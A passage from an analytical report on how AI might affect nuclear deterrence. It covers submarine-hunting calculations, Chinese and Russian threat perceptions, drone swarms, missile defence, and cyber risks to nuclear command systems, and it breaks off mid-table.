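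Geography puts China at a clearer disadvantage. A submarine leaving the Yellow Sea or the East China Sea for the open Pacific has to pass through a strait, where the hunter can wait instead of searching an ocean. Five seabed arrays in a line would cover the Miyako Strait if each could detect a slow submarine 30 km away, and 25 would be needed if the range were only 5 km, the lower end of the Chinese estimate. Either number is affordable, and software that extended the range or distinguished submarines from passing ships would be more useful there than in mid-ocean. According to Jamestown's summary of their views, Chinese analysts think UUVs are cheap enough for China, in turn, to post large numbers at the choke points that other countries' SSBNs must use.

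China can avoid the straits by keeping its submarines in a bastion, an area of nearby waters protected by its own ships and aircraft, provided their missiles can reach the target from there. US attack submarines and UUVs may still enter. Zhao Tong and Li Bin, whom Jia and Wang quote, warn that a UUV is equally dangerous to China's attack submarines and its SSBNs, so even if Washington meant to threaten only the attack submarines, Beijing might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was at risk and respond forcefully. Washington could mistake that response for aggression. This could happen even if UUVs were bad at finding SSBNs, as long as Chinese leaders thought they might be good at it.

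### How many vehicles it would take

Jia and Wang reply that a limited number of UUVs could hardly locate and sink every missile submarine in the ocean. They give no figures, but a standard formula from search theory, which the American mathematician Bernard Koopman derived, allows a rough test. If a searcher moves at random through an area that contains one submarine, the chance of finding it is

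P = 1 − e^(−wvt/A)

Here *w* is the width of the strip the sensor covers, *v* is the searcher's speed, *t* is the search time and *A* is the area, so *wvt* is the area swept. The chance rises quickly at first and then levels off, because the searcher increasingly covers water it has already searched, and the submarine may have moved into water that was empty when it was searched.

Suppose each UUV can hear a submarine up to 5 km away on either side, so that *w* is 10 km, and searches at 10 km/h for 100 hours. It sweeps 10,000 square kilometres, so in an area of one million square kilometres, *wvt/A* is 0.01 for each vehicle.

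| UUVs searching | Chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 63% | 6% |
| 300 | 95% | 74% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

The last column is the chance of finding one submarine raised to the sixth power, which assumes the six searches are independent. Finding one submarine is therefore much easier than finding all six. But China rarely has many of its six submarines at sea, and an attacker could strike the others in port.

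The US Navy could conceivably field 300 or 500 UUVs, so on these figures Jia and Wang's reply looks weak. However, most of the example's assumptions favour the searcher. Each UUV detects every submarine within 5 km and raises no false alarms. The submarines stay in a known area and do not try to evade detection, and nobody jams or sinks the UUVs. The only assumption that hurts the searcher is that the UUVs move at random, since they would waste less effort if they coordinated their routes.

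More realistic figures greatly increase the number of vehicles needed. The Chinese navy study gives a ship's long towed array a range of only 1 to 6 km against a slow submarine, and a small UUV cannot carry an array of that size. At a range of 1 km, a 95 per cent chance of finding one submarine requires 1,500 vehicles instead of 300. Stefanick estimates China's likely patrol waters at about three million square kilometres, which raises the number to 4,500. The search also takes twice as long if a UUV meets one false contact for every ten hours of searching and spends ten hours checking it.

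AI could bring these numbers back down. Doubling the detection range would halve the number of vehicles needed, and a program that quickly rejected false contacts would save much of the lost time. But AI cannot easily make up for a patrol area three times as large and a sensor with a fifth of the range. Jia and Wang's conclusion therefore holds for now, though it depends on sensor quality and the price of UUVs as well as the size of the ocean.

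Stefanick ran a similar calculation for crewed attack submarines, which have much better sonar. He assumed that the United States would use ten of them, a fifth of the 50 it had in 2022, to hunt five SSBNs in three million square kilometres. Each could hear an SSBN 10 km away, and each pair knew which fifth of the area its target was in. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five SSBNs was about 10 per cent. After about 180 days, it was 77 per cent, and the chance of having found any given SSBN was 95 per cent. A disarming strike requires the attacker to locate all the submarines at nearly the same time, but a search of this kind would find them one by one over months.

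### Following a submarine after the first contact

Unless the attacker sinks each submarine as soon as it is found, it has to follow the first while looking for the rest. UUVs are badly suited to this because a vehicle that relies on passive sonar must manoeuvre to judge distance. It therefore has to travel faster than its target, which drains its battery. Stefanick cites a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy, which calculated that a large UUV with an improved power system could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, or 560 km at 19 km/h. That is roughly 12 days at the slower speed and little more than one at the faster, while an SSBN can stay at sea for months.

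UUVs could trail a submarine in relays, but its route can't be known in advance. If a vehicle can signal for a replacement over a distance of 10 km, another has to be within that distance wherever the submarine goes. Stefanick calculates that a patrol area of ten million square kilometres, closer to the area open to US submarines, would require about 100,000 vehicles. At the same spacing, one million square kilometres would require 10,000. A signal that carries 10 km would probably also alert the submarine.

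The attacker can avoid most of this by waiting outside the port and trailing each SSBN from the moment it leaves. American submarines did this to Soviet ones during the Cold War, long before modern AI, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy knew where every Soviet missile submarine was. Trailing is the most serious threat to a fleet of six SSBNs that sails from a few known bases.

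However, the defender also knows where to look. China can place sensors along the route out of port and send the SSBN past them, so that any submarine or UUV trailing it has to pass them too. Further out, the two sides search for each other. If China's sensors would find an American submarine at three times the rate at which that submarine would find a Chinese one, China will make the first detection 75% of the time. AI also helps the defender, because fixed sensors record the same stretch of sea for years and give software far more data to learn from than a visiting submarine can gather. Chinese authors have also proposed using UUVs as decoys to lure hunters away.

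Stefanick concludes from this that new technology will probably do more to protect SSBNs than to threaten them over the next 20 years. His case is strong for the open ocean but less certain for China, because it assumes that China keeps control of the air and the sea surface over its bastions, which a war with the United States would put in doubt. Harvard's Belfer Center, summarizing Sanchez's article, likewise applies his reassurance only to SSBN forces that are "currently survivable". If American submarines can already follow the Jin class, the finding that AI adds little would not reassure Beijing.

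### China as the hunter

The most widely reported recent Chinese claims about AI and submarines concern China's ability to find other countries' boats. Stephen Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* (2025), in the *South China Morning Post*, described a Chinese defence industry study suggesting that AI could soon make it nearly impossible for a submarine to escape. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reported a detection rate of 95 per cent and suggested that the study might be psychological warfare, meant to persuade opponents that they were powerless. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence research group, pointed out that this would require several layers of connected active and passive sensors. It would presumably also require a lot of data on how each target submarine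 sounds.

These conditions are hard to meet in the mid-Pacific but easier to meet near China's coast, where China is building the sensors. Stefanick cites a 2017 plan to spend more than two billion yuan (about $300 million) on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. In *Assessing the Progress of China's Underwater Warfare*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, Lo and Chen (2026) judge that China's own UUVs have moved from technical trials to operational deployment. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential undersea build-up since the Cold War.

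A 5 per cent survival rate for submarines hunted by China does not show that Chinese engineers expect the same for their own. The figure may reflect confidence, since the network used to hunt American attack submarines also protects Chinese SSBNs from them. But an official who believes the figure has reason to worry about what the US Navy could do with similar software, particularly at the straits, where the United States and Japan already have sensors.

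### Russia's northern and Pacific bastions

Russia has more missile submarines than China and has been defending them for longer. The Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines in bastions late in the Cold War, and Stefanick places Russia's current patrol areas in the Barents and Kara Seas in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. These areas cover about three million square kilometres, roughly the same as China's patrol areas, so the search calculations apply to both countries. However, Russia's newer Borei-class submarines are probably quieter than China's Jin class. The Barents Sea is also getting noisier by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping grows, and the added noise helps submarines there hide.

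The Russian statements that Stefanick quotes are about equipment rather than US AI. Rubin, the bureau that designs Russia's submarines, has promoted a UUV called Surrogat with a range of about 1,400 km. It can imitate the submarine it accompanies to draw attackers away. It can also search with active sonar, which a crewed submarine avoids because the pulse would reveal its position. Rubin argues that the UUV can take this risk because it is small and agile, and so very hard to hit. The newspaper *Izvestia* reported in 2016 on a network of seabed sensors called Harmony, with a control centre on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russia has also developed ways to disrupt Norway's undersea sensors in the Norwegian Sea.

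All this responds to an old fear that Russia's missile submarines will be followed. The CIA judged in 1972 that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to confront Western submarines on the routes to the open sea. AI may worsen a threat that Russian planners already took seriously. NATO's expansion may worry them more now, since Finland's membership has brought the alliance within 200 km of the most sensitive northern submarine bases.

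China and Russia are developing similar defences, which Stefanick attributes to similar problems rather than deliberate cooperation. But in August 2025 their navies linked communications and shared tracking data in real time during an anti-submarine exercise near Vladivostok, according to Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*.

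## Precision strike, drone swarms and missile defence

An attacker that finds a launcher or a submarine must also be able to destroy it. The United States could do this with nuclear missiles, but Chinese and Russian writers also fear an attack with conventional weapons, which a US president might be more willing to order. In the scenario that writers in both countries describe, conventional missiles, aircraft and drones destroy most of the nuclear force, and missile defence then stops whatever the victim launches in retaliation.

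### Counting the survivors

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with three warheads on each, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, so the attacker can be almost certain that some will survive. Five surviving launchers can fire 15 warheads, and if missile defence stops 80 per cent of them, three reach their targets.

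The calculation is 100 × 3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 3, where 0.05 is the share of launchers that survive and 0.2 is the share of warheads that get past the defences. Halving either share halves the result, so better American drones can weaken the victim's retaliation as much as better American interceptors can.

Missile defence also raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether. The chance that none of one launcher's warheads arrives is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8³, or 0.9756. The chance that no warhead arrives from any of the 100 launchers is 0.9756¹⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent.

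| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers surviving, on average | Warheads arriving, on average | Chance of no retaliation without missile defence | Chance of no retaliation with missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 0.003% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 5 | 3 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 98% | 2 | 1.2 | 13% | 38% |

In practice the connection is even closer, because a defender has a limited number of interceptors. Suppose it has 45, about as many as the United States kept in Alaska and California in 2025, and each has a 42 per cent chance of hitting its target. Against 15 surviving warheads it can fire three at each, which stops about 80 per cent. Against the full 300 warheads the same interceptors would stop about 19, or 6 per cent. A defence that is nearly useless against an intact force can therefore work quite well against the few warheads left after a strike. This is why Chinese and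 Russian writers are rarely reassured when Washington describes its missile defence as too small to threaten them.

### Russia's massed aerospace attack

Russian military writers call their version of the scenario a massed aerospace attack. It opens with cruise missiles, hypersonic missiles, drones and jamming against air defences, warning radars and command posts. Further waves then hit the nuclear forces while Russia's leaders are still working out what has happened. In the scenario, the first blow would come from Prompt Global Strike, a US plan from the 2000s for conventional weapons that could hit any point on Earth within about an hour. Russia's 2014 military doctrine put strategic missile defence, "global strike", weapons in space and long-range conventional precision weapons in a single entry on its list of military dangers.

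Speed matters most against targets that can move or fire. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h needs almost two hours to cover 1,700 km, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 75 km in that time. A hypersonic missile averaging 6,000 km/h needs 17 minutes, in which the launcher can travel 11 km. However, the conventional hypersonic missiles developed from Prompt Global Strike have ranges of a few thousand kilometres at most, and the United States has few of them. It would have to use slower weapons for most of a large attack, which would give Russia more warning than the scenario assumes.

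Senior Russian officers still take the danger seriously. *Lengthening the bridge* (Massicot, 2021), written for the NATO Defense College, reviews four articles from *Military Thought*. In the first, from 2019, Major General A. Sterlin of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate and two reserve colonels name three threats: the US "global missile defence system", long-range conventional precision strike, and new intermediate-range weapons near Russia's borders. They want Russia to be able to attack US missile defences with conventional weapons, especially those on ships, so that enough Russian nuclear missiles could get through afterwards. Two officers from the General Staff's academy, Evsiukov and Khriapin, made a similar case in 2020 for using lasers and hypersonic missiles against enemy satellites and missile defences. These plans make sense only if the officers expect Russia to retaliate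 with a depleted force, since its full arsenal could overwhelm the interceptors.

General Salyukov, then commander of the Ground Forces, and Colonel Shigin wrote in April 2021 that Russia needs missiles able to destroy "prompt global strike" weapons in the opening phase of a conflict. If Russia has to hit these weapons before they are fired, and the United States knows it, both sides have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

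The threat these officers describe does not involve AI, at least in Massicot's summaries. AI does appear in the fourth article, where two retired colonels, Vokin and Makarov, describe weapons they want Russia to build. They point out that a ballistic missile suits fixed targets with known coordinates, such as cities and bases, and that its predictable path makes it easier to intercept. They propose instead a winged vehicle that uses AI to recognise its target, check it, and switch to another in flight. It could also carry combat robots over very long distances. They argue that such weapons could be so effective that Russia would not need nuclear ones.

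Vokin and Makarov present this as an opportunity, but an American weapon of the same kind would be a serious threat to Russia's 198 road-mobile ICBM launchers. It could fly to the area where a satellite last detected a launcher and search for it from there, so the launcher would get much less protection from driving away during the missile's flight. Neither country is known to have such a weapon with intercontinental range. Russian military leaders expect more modest gains for their own forces. Massicot reports their forecast that AI will make reconnaissance and targeting 2.5 times as efficient and double the accuracy of strikes. The basis for these figures is unclear, but the forecast suggests that they see AI mainly as a way to improve existing weapons.

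The civilian analyst Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, divides military AI into systems on board weapons and systems that help commanders decide, and notes that drone swarms combine the two. He expects onboard AI to improve long-range precision weapons, hypersonic missiles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. In his view, non-nuclear weapons are becoming more like nuclear ones in the strategic tasks they can perform, though not in destructive power. He also notes that Russia's nuclear deterrence policy of November 2024 lists aerial drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and space-based anti-satellite weapons among the new threats. The list as he gives it does not include AI, so Moscow seems to be worried about these weapons whether or not they use it.

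### The attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers with small drones, and came closer than any earlier operation to testing part of the scenario. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near the air bases. The drones, 117 of them according to the SBU, struck aircraft at four bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, among them Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Far fewer were destroyed. Kristensen and colleagues put the number at seven bombers.

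AI had a supporting role. Operators flew the drones remotely over Russia's own mobile phone network. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when they reached the target. This is a military advantage because jamming, the usual defence against small drones, does little against one that no longer needs a pilot. But the aircraft stood in the open at known airfields, so nobody needed AI to find them. The hardest part of the operation was moving lorries full of explosives across Russia without being caught, which depended mainly on spies and drivers rather than the hypersonic missiles of the usual scenario.

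Four years before the attack, Salyukov and Shigin had raised concerns about losses of this kind. Some Russian aircraft and ships can launch both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Massicot explains that losing them in the conventional phase of a war would reduce Russia's nuclear potential. Salyukov and Shigin wanted the Ground Forces to take over some conventional missions to keep these aircraft and ships out of danger. They had expected the losses to come from combat against a major power, but Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed bombers on the ground.

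Russian officials publicly played down the damage. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and would be repaired, but some pro-war bloggers compared the attack to Pearl Harbor. CNA's *Russia's Evolving Threat Perceptions* (2025), a podcast episode by a US research organisation, presents the war in Ukraine as reinforcing Moscow's existing threat perceptions, not changing them. The bomber attack fits this description because it gave Russian planners a vivid example of something they already feared.

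The attack also exposed a gap in Russia's nuclear policy. The policy allows nuclear use in response to a massive drone launch if the drones cross the Russian border, but these took off inside Russia. It also allows nuclear use in response to attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response. That condition might have applied, but the silos, mobile launchers and submarines were untouched, and Russia could still retaliate with almost its whole nuclear force. Moscow did not use nuclear weapons, which shows that conventional attacks on nuclear forces can stay below the nuclear threshold, though it would be rash to assume the same of a larger attack by the United States.

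### China's "non-nuclear strategic weapons"

Chinese writers worried about strategic non-nuclear weapons, which they call "non-nuclear strategic weapons" (非核战略武器), before they took an interest in AI. The Jamestown Foundation cites Zhang Yan, a scholar at China's National Defense University, who wrote in 2018 that precision guidance and information networks had made it possible to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Another Chinese analyst argued in 2019 that better US detection, tracking and precision attack were weakening the mutual vulnerability on which deterrence depends.

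The starkest version of the argument appeared in *PLA Daily* on 20 July 2021, where Xu Lin and co-authors wrote that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and pre-emptively strike an opponent's ability to retaliate. Jamestown's account lists the targets as missiles and other delivery vehicles, command and communications sites, and early warning systems. The result could be "unilaterally assured destruction" (单方面确保摧毁). The phrase plays on mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and describes a world in which only one side can.

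Xu and his co-authors were enthusiastic about AI, but they also warned that an enemy could mislead an AI system by working out which information it relies on, then exposing or hiding that information. The same weakness would affect an American swarm searching for Chinese launchers.

Jia and Wang reject the conclusion but accept that swarms are cheap and hard to disable. Losing one radar aircraft can disable a whole formation in a traditional force, while a swarm doesn't depend on any single aircraft. Training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs between 3 and 11 million dollars, whereas a trained program can be copied into every drone. ALPHA, an air combat program that beat experienced pilots in simulations in 2016, could run on a 35-dollar computer. When Jia and Wang wrote in 2020, no defence against swarms was cheap enough.

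Numbers alone can defeat an air defence. If a base has 50 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of hitting, it will shoot down about 45 attackers. About five would get through in an attack by 50 cruise missiles, compared with about 155 in an attack by 200 drones.

Coordination, which depends more on AI, may matter just as much. Suppose an attacker sends 200 drones against 100 launchers, and each drone has a 78 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the attacker assigns two drones to each launcher in advance, about five launchers survive on average, as in the earlier example, and many of the second drones hit launchers that are already destroyed. If the drones can detect which launchers have been destroyed and switch to new targets, destroying all 100 takes about 128 drones on average (100 ÷ 0.78), which leaves 72 spare.

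This is an ideal case, because the drones have to recognise a wrecked launcher through smoke, exchange messages under jamming, and arrive before the surviving crews drive away or fire. But it shows how software could let the same number of drones, with the same warheads, destroy every launcher in a strike that would otherwise leave five.

### Small warheads and hard targets

Jia and Wang raise the main objection to the swarm scenario, which is that drones with conventional explosives cannot break silos. A rough calculation supports them. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield. A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead has the yield of 100 million kg of TNT, two million times that of a drone carrying 50 kg. The cube root of two million is about 126, so the drone has to explode at 1/126 of the warhead's distance from the silo to produce the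 same pressure.

If the nuclear warhead can destroy a silo from 250 metres away, cube-root scaling implies that the drone has to come within two metres, where it faces a thick concrete and steel lid built to withstand much larger explosions. Li Bin assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher up to 2.875 km away, which by the same rule gives the drone a lethal radius of about 23 metres. Cube-root scaling is only a rough guide over such a wide range of yields, but no reasonable correction would eliminate the difference between the two targets.

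Bigger conventional bombs can penetrate concrete, but large aircraft must carry them over each silo. Jia and Wang quote Amos Yadlin, an Israeli security expert, as saying that physics forces weapons designers to trade one quality for another, so a drone cannot be cheap, light, fast, smart, long-range and powerful at once. Of these qualities, AI provides only the smartness. A drone small enough to buy by the thousand usually has a short range, and China's silo fields are deep in the country's interior.

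The attack on the Russian bomber bases weakens the objection about range, because lorries carried the drones most of the way. It does not weaken the objection about explosive power, because most of Russia's bombers survived even though parked bombers are among the easiest targets to destroy in any nuclear force.

Xu and his co-authors also listed targets other than silos. Radars, antennas and communications vehicles are fragile and hard to hide once they transmit. China is particularly exposed to such attacks because its warheads have to travel from storage to the missiles. A swarm that stopped the warheads from arriving would leave the missiles unarmed without damaging the silos.

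Jia and Wang's own view that AI makes bases and radars easier to destroy in a conventional war supports this point. They add that drone swarms will not replace these sites soon, because large radars need space and power. Some of these sites may also serve nuclear forces. They accept that entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces could lead to accidental escalation, but they treat it as a separate risk and still conclude that AI hardly affects nuclear deterrence. Their argument is convincing for silos and tunnels but much less so for the systems that connect them.

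Other Chinese scholars worry about attacks on people. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in a *Global Review* article on AI in US military strategy, describe precision strike as the ultimate means of "decapitation" because it can single out an individual. They cite the US drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, and Ukraine's use of American facial recognition software, which they say helped it target Russian generals. They suggest that precision strike could reduce both the attacker's battlefield deaths and accidental civilian deaths to zero.

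None of this is good evidence that such a strike could kill Chinese leaders, who would be in bunkers behind working air defences during a crisis. Soleimani was travelling by road from Baghdad's airport, and people controlled the drone that killed him. Jia and Wang had already criticised an earlier scholar's claim that intelligent weapons would bring casualties close to zero, saying it lacked evidence. Still, fear of decapitation matters for nuclear policy even if the attack would probably fail, because a government that doubts its leaders would live long enough to authorise a launch has a reason to let others authorise it.

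### From faster decisions to faster strikes

Ding and Jiang are less interested in swarms than in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a concept the Pentagon set out in 2022 for connecting the sensors and weapons of all its armed services in real time. In an older force, information about a target passes along a fixed chain from a sensor to an analyst, a commander and a particular weapon. Ding and Jiang expect AI to turn this chain into a mesh, in which several steps run at once and any suitable weapon can be assigned the target. Working through the possible courses of action would then take seconds instead of days.

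A network that can choose among a submarine, a bomber and a drone could endanger Chinese launchers more than a better missile would, because a weapon will more often be close by and a launcher will have less time to escape. But the network can assign a target only to weapons within reach. Few weapons can reach most of China's interior, and any that the United States moves closer are exposed to attack.

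Ding and Jiang's argument that AI improves strikes is weaker for nuclear weapons. They include among AI upgrades a redesigned component that lets US warheads explode at a more exact moment. The component does make the warheads more dangerous to hardened targets, and it threatens silos more than any drone swarm does. But it relies on sensors and timing, and nothing in their description of it involves machine learning, so it is an example of Chinese authors classifying ordinary progress in accuracy as AI.

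### What AI adds to missile defence

The final part of Ding and Jiang's argument concerns missile defence. They report that the US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to testing its systems, to detecting, tracking and identifying targets, and to command and interception. Their example is Pathfinder, which the US military's North American commands use to sift data from the chain of warning radars in the far north. Pathfinder has proved able to detect and track small drones. Planned upgrades to the radars are meant to improve detection of bombers and cruise missiles.

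Pathfinder is evidence of better air defence, which matters more to Russia, with its 60 nuclear-capable bombers, than to China, with 20. It shows little about stopping ICBMs, the core of China's deterrent. Jia and Wang deny that AI changes much in defence against ICBMs. A warhead coasting through space or falling towards its target moves far too fast for drones to intercept, so the defence still depends on large, expensive interceptors. AI can help these interceptors recognise the target, but it doesn't make them cheaper and does little to make them more reliable overall. Hypersonic weapons are even harder to stop, because they manoeuvre and the defender cannot calculate their path.

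They may underrate the value of telling warheads from decoys. A missile can release light decoys along with its warheads, and in space, where there is no air to slow them, the two travel together. Suppose each of the 15 warheads in the earlier example comes with four decoys. The defender now sees 75 objects and has 45 interceptors. If it cannot tell warheads from decoys, it can fire at only 45 objects, of which nine on average are warheads. At a 42 per cent hit rate, it destroys about four warheads and 11 arrive. If software picks out every decoy, the defender can again fire three interceptors at each warhead, destroying about 12 and letting three through.

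AI is unlikely to recognise every decoy, because Jia and Wang's point about missing signals also applies here. If a decoy has the same temperature, shape and motion as a warhead, there may be no difference for the software to learn. The defender also has few recordings of real Chinese decoys to train it on. AI could still identify poorly designed decoys, and Chinese engineers cannot easily know which of theirs it would identify.

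### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence system, later named Golden Dome. Earlier US plans had concentrated on small attacks from countries such as North Korea, but this one is also meant to stop attacks from Russia and China. It includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in their boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when their engines are burning. The order also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch, so the plan includes strike as well as defence.

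In a joint statement on strategic stability in May 2025, China and Russia called the project deeply destabilising. They complained that it ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons and encourages the development of means to destroy missiles before launch. Their objections concern interceptors and pre-launch attack, and have little to do with AI. Stefanovich, writing before the statement, connects missile defence and AI more directly. He cites a contract under which the US company Anduril will supply software that lets military satellites, including some used for early warning, exchange and process data autonomously. He also describes a cycle in which US missile defence led Russia to develop new nuclear delivery systems, which Washington then used to justify its own nuclear programmes.

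Orbital interceptors could also avoid a problem that Jia and Wang saw with drones. They thought drones were suited to boost-phase interception in theory, but would have to fly as far into China as drones hunting the launchers. A satellite passes overhead without needing a nearby base or a way through air defences. It would also attack a hypersonic glider while the glider was still on its rocket, before it could manoeuvre.

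Time is the main difficulty, and faster software would help measurably. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and an interceptor leaves its satellite at 4 km per second. If detection and decision take 60 seconds, 120 seconds remain, and the interceptor can reach a missile up to 480 km away. If automation cuts the delay to 20 seconds, it can reach one up to 640 km away. Each satellite then covers 78 per cent more area, so the same coverage needs about 44 per cent fewer satellites. A person would have hardly any time to check the decision, though a mistaken interception is less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch.

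Even then, many missiles launched together from one region could overwhelm the defence, because the satellites orbit the Earth and most are out of range at any moment. If keeping one interceptor within reach of a Chinese silo field takes 560 satellites with one interceptor each, stopping 100 missiles launched at once would take about 56,000. Stopping the five that survive a disarming first strike would take 2,800. Washington could afford the smaller number much sooner, but that number would be enough only after such a strike.

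## Cyber attack on command and warning systems

The crew of a missile that survives an attack can normally retaliate only if they receive an order to fire. That order depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Some Chinese writers think an enemy could use AI to disable or deceive NC3, and so prevent retaliation without finding any launchers or submarines.

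In the earlier example of 100 launchers, the chance that none survives is 0.6 per cent. Suppose the attacker also has a 50 per cent chance of disabling the one system that carries launch orders. The chance of no retaliation rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.006, or about 50 per cent, because surviving launchers cannot receive orders if that system fails. With three separate systems, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, it falls to about 13 per cent. But if all three run the same faulty software, one attack may disable them together, which would bring the chance back to about 50 per cent. Building more launchers would make almost no difference to the 13 and 50 per cent figures.

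### Which parts are exposed

The best public descriptions of China's NC3 come from outside the country. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) bases its description largely on a 2024 report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. Lower command posts are underground, on road vehicles or in aircraft. Warning would come from satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars for detecting low-flying cruise missiles. Joint theatre command posts would collect and analyse the data.

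If this description is right, the direct route for orders gives an attacker fewer places to break in. The warning data is more exposed because it passes through command posts that would also be running a conventional war. An enemy might attack their computers for conventional reasons and unintentionally cut off China's nuclear warning data. China also needs its communications to work for longer than Russia does, since it has to order its warheads out of storage before it can order a launch.

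In *Intelligent Autonomous Weapon*, Huang (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, writes that an enemy could attack the design, production, storage and transport of nuclear weapons as well as their launch. He calls data and communication systems the key targets, and writes that 13 areas of a nuclear weapons system are vulnerable, most of them connected with data and communication. He credits this figure to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, but his footnote leads to a 2018 report by Chatham House, a London think tank, so the figure is not a Chinese assessment of Chinese systems.

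Some of the military writing also draws on Western work. The June 2020 article by the PLA analysts Wen Lihao and Long Kun followed James Johnson's article in a cyber policy journal and was about how AI and cyber attack together would affect nuclear safety.

### From a software flaw to pressure to fire

In October 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, described this danger most directly. The Jamestown Foundation summarises their argument along with similar Chinese work. AI programs can search large amounts of data for weaknesses in a target system, including flaws its makers do not know about, and malicious software can rewrite its own code to avoid detection. An attack might then "paralyse" (瘫痪) nuclear weapons systems so fast that the victim has little time to detect it, issue a warning or identify the attacker. In a crisis, this adds to the pressure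 to use nuclear weapons, especially for a country that plans to launch on warning.

The pressure comes largely from not knowing what a failure means. Suppose a warning network has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day through an ordinary fault, and a 90 per cent chance of failing if an enemy is about to strike. In calm times, leaders might put the chance of a strike that day at 1 in 10,000. If the network then fails, the chance that a strike is coming is

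0.0001 × 0.9 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.9 per cent

In a severe crisis they might start from a probability of 1 in 100, and the same calculation gives 48 per cent. A fault that would be a repair job in the first case could then look like the start of a nuclear war.

Finding out who caused the failure may take much longer than the 14-minute missile flight in Li Bin's calculation. Huang warns that naming the wrong attacker could be catastrophic. He adds that a third party might use AI to break into one country's nuclear systems to set two nuclear powers against each other. Liu and Li, who also wrote about decapitation strikes, argue that because AI is hard to trace and spreads easily, it weakens nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works by threatening to punish an attacker, so it loses force when the victim cannot tell whom to punish.

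The time-pressure argument fits Russia's forces better than China's present ones. Russia can launch many of its missiles within minutes, whereas China would first have to mount most of its warheads on their missiles. China's leaders would therefore have less opportunity to fire early if they suddenly lost communications. They might still start moving warheads, which the United States could mistake for preparation to attack. As China keeps more missiles armed, the 2021 argument will apply to it more strongly.

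### The North Korean precedent

Huang uses two US operations to show that governments attack nuclear systems through computers, even though some strategists think these systems should be off limits. The Bush administration tried to get into the supply chain for North Korea's missile parts, and the Obama administration tried to disrupt the country's nuclear weapons programme with cyber and electronic attacks. Huang cites a March 2017 *New York Times* article.

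Jamestown presents these operations as a sign of what China might face, but Huang does not draw that conclusion. He writes only that the two administrations tried, without saying whether they succeeded. The operations also targeted a weapons programme in peacetime, and disabling a deployed force's command system during a war would be a different task. China builds its own missiles, so its supply chain probably offers fewer openings than North Korea's. Still, the precedent gives Chinese officials a good reason to doubt any American assurance that nuclear systems are off limits.

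Ding and Jiang write that China is also developing new capabilities to weaken an opponent's nuclear surveillance, command and communications, and they mention electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons among the areas of progress. US planners could therefore make much the same argument about Chinese technology.

### Defenders can search for the same flaws

Chinese authors also make the main counter-argument, that AI helps defenders. Huang expects AI to help both attackers and defenders find weak points in nuclear systems. Jamestown reports that some Chinese writers foresee a race in which countries keep finding flaws in each other's nuclear systems while repairing their own.

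Chinese network-security engineers have argued that AI helps both attackers and defenders, though they were writing about computer networks in general. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) list threats such as automated attacks that overwhelm a network, convincing impersonation of trusted people, and malicious code that picks its targets precisely. They expect later attacks to adapt to their surroundings and coordinate with one another. In the same journal issue, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* that AI can greatly strengthen defence because it copes well with huge, varied and fast-changing data. Fang Binxing worked on both articles.

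Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose a command system contains 20 serious flaws, and the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. If the defender finds and repairs each flaw with probability *d*, and the attacker finds each with probability *a*, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))²⁰.

| | Defender repairs each flaw | Attacker finds each flaw | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
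|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 90% | 50% | 64% |
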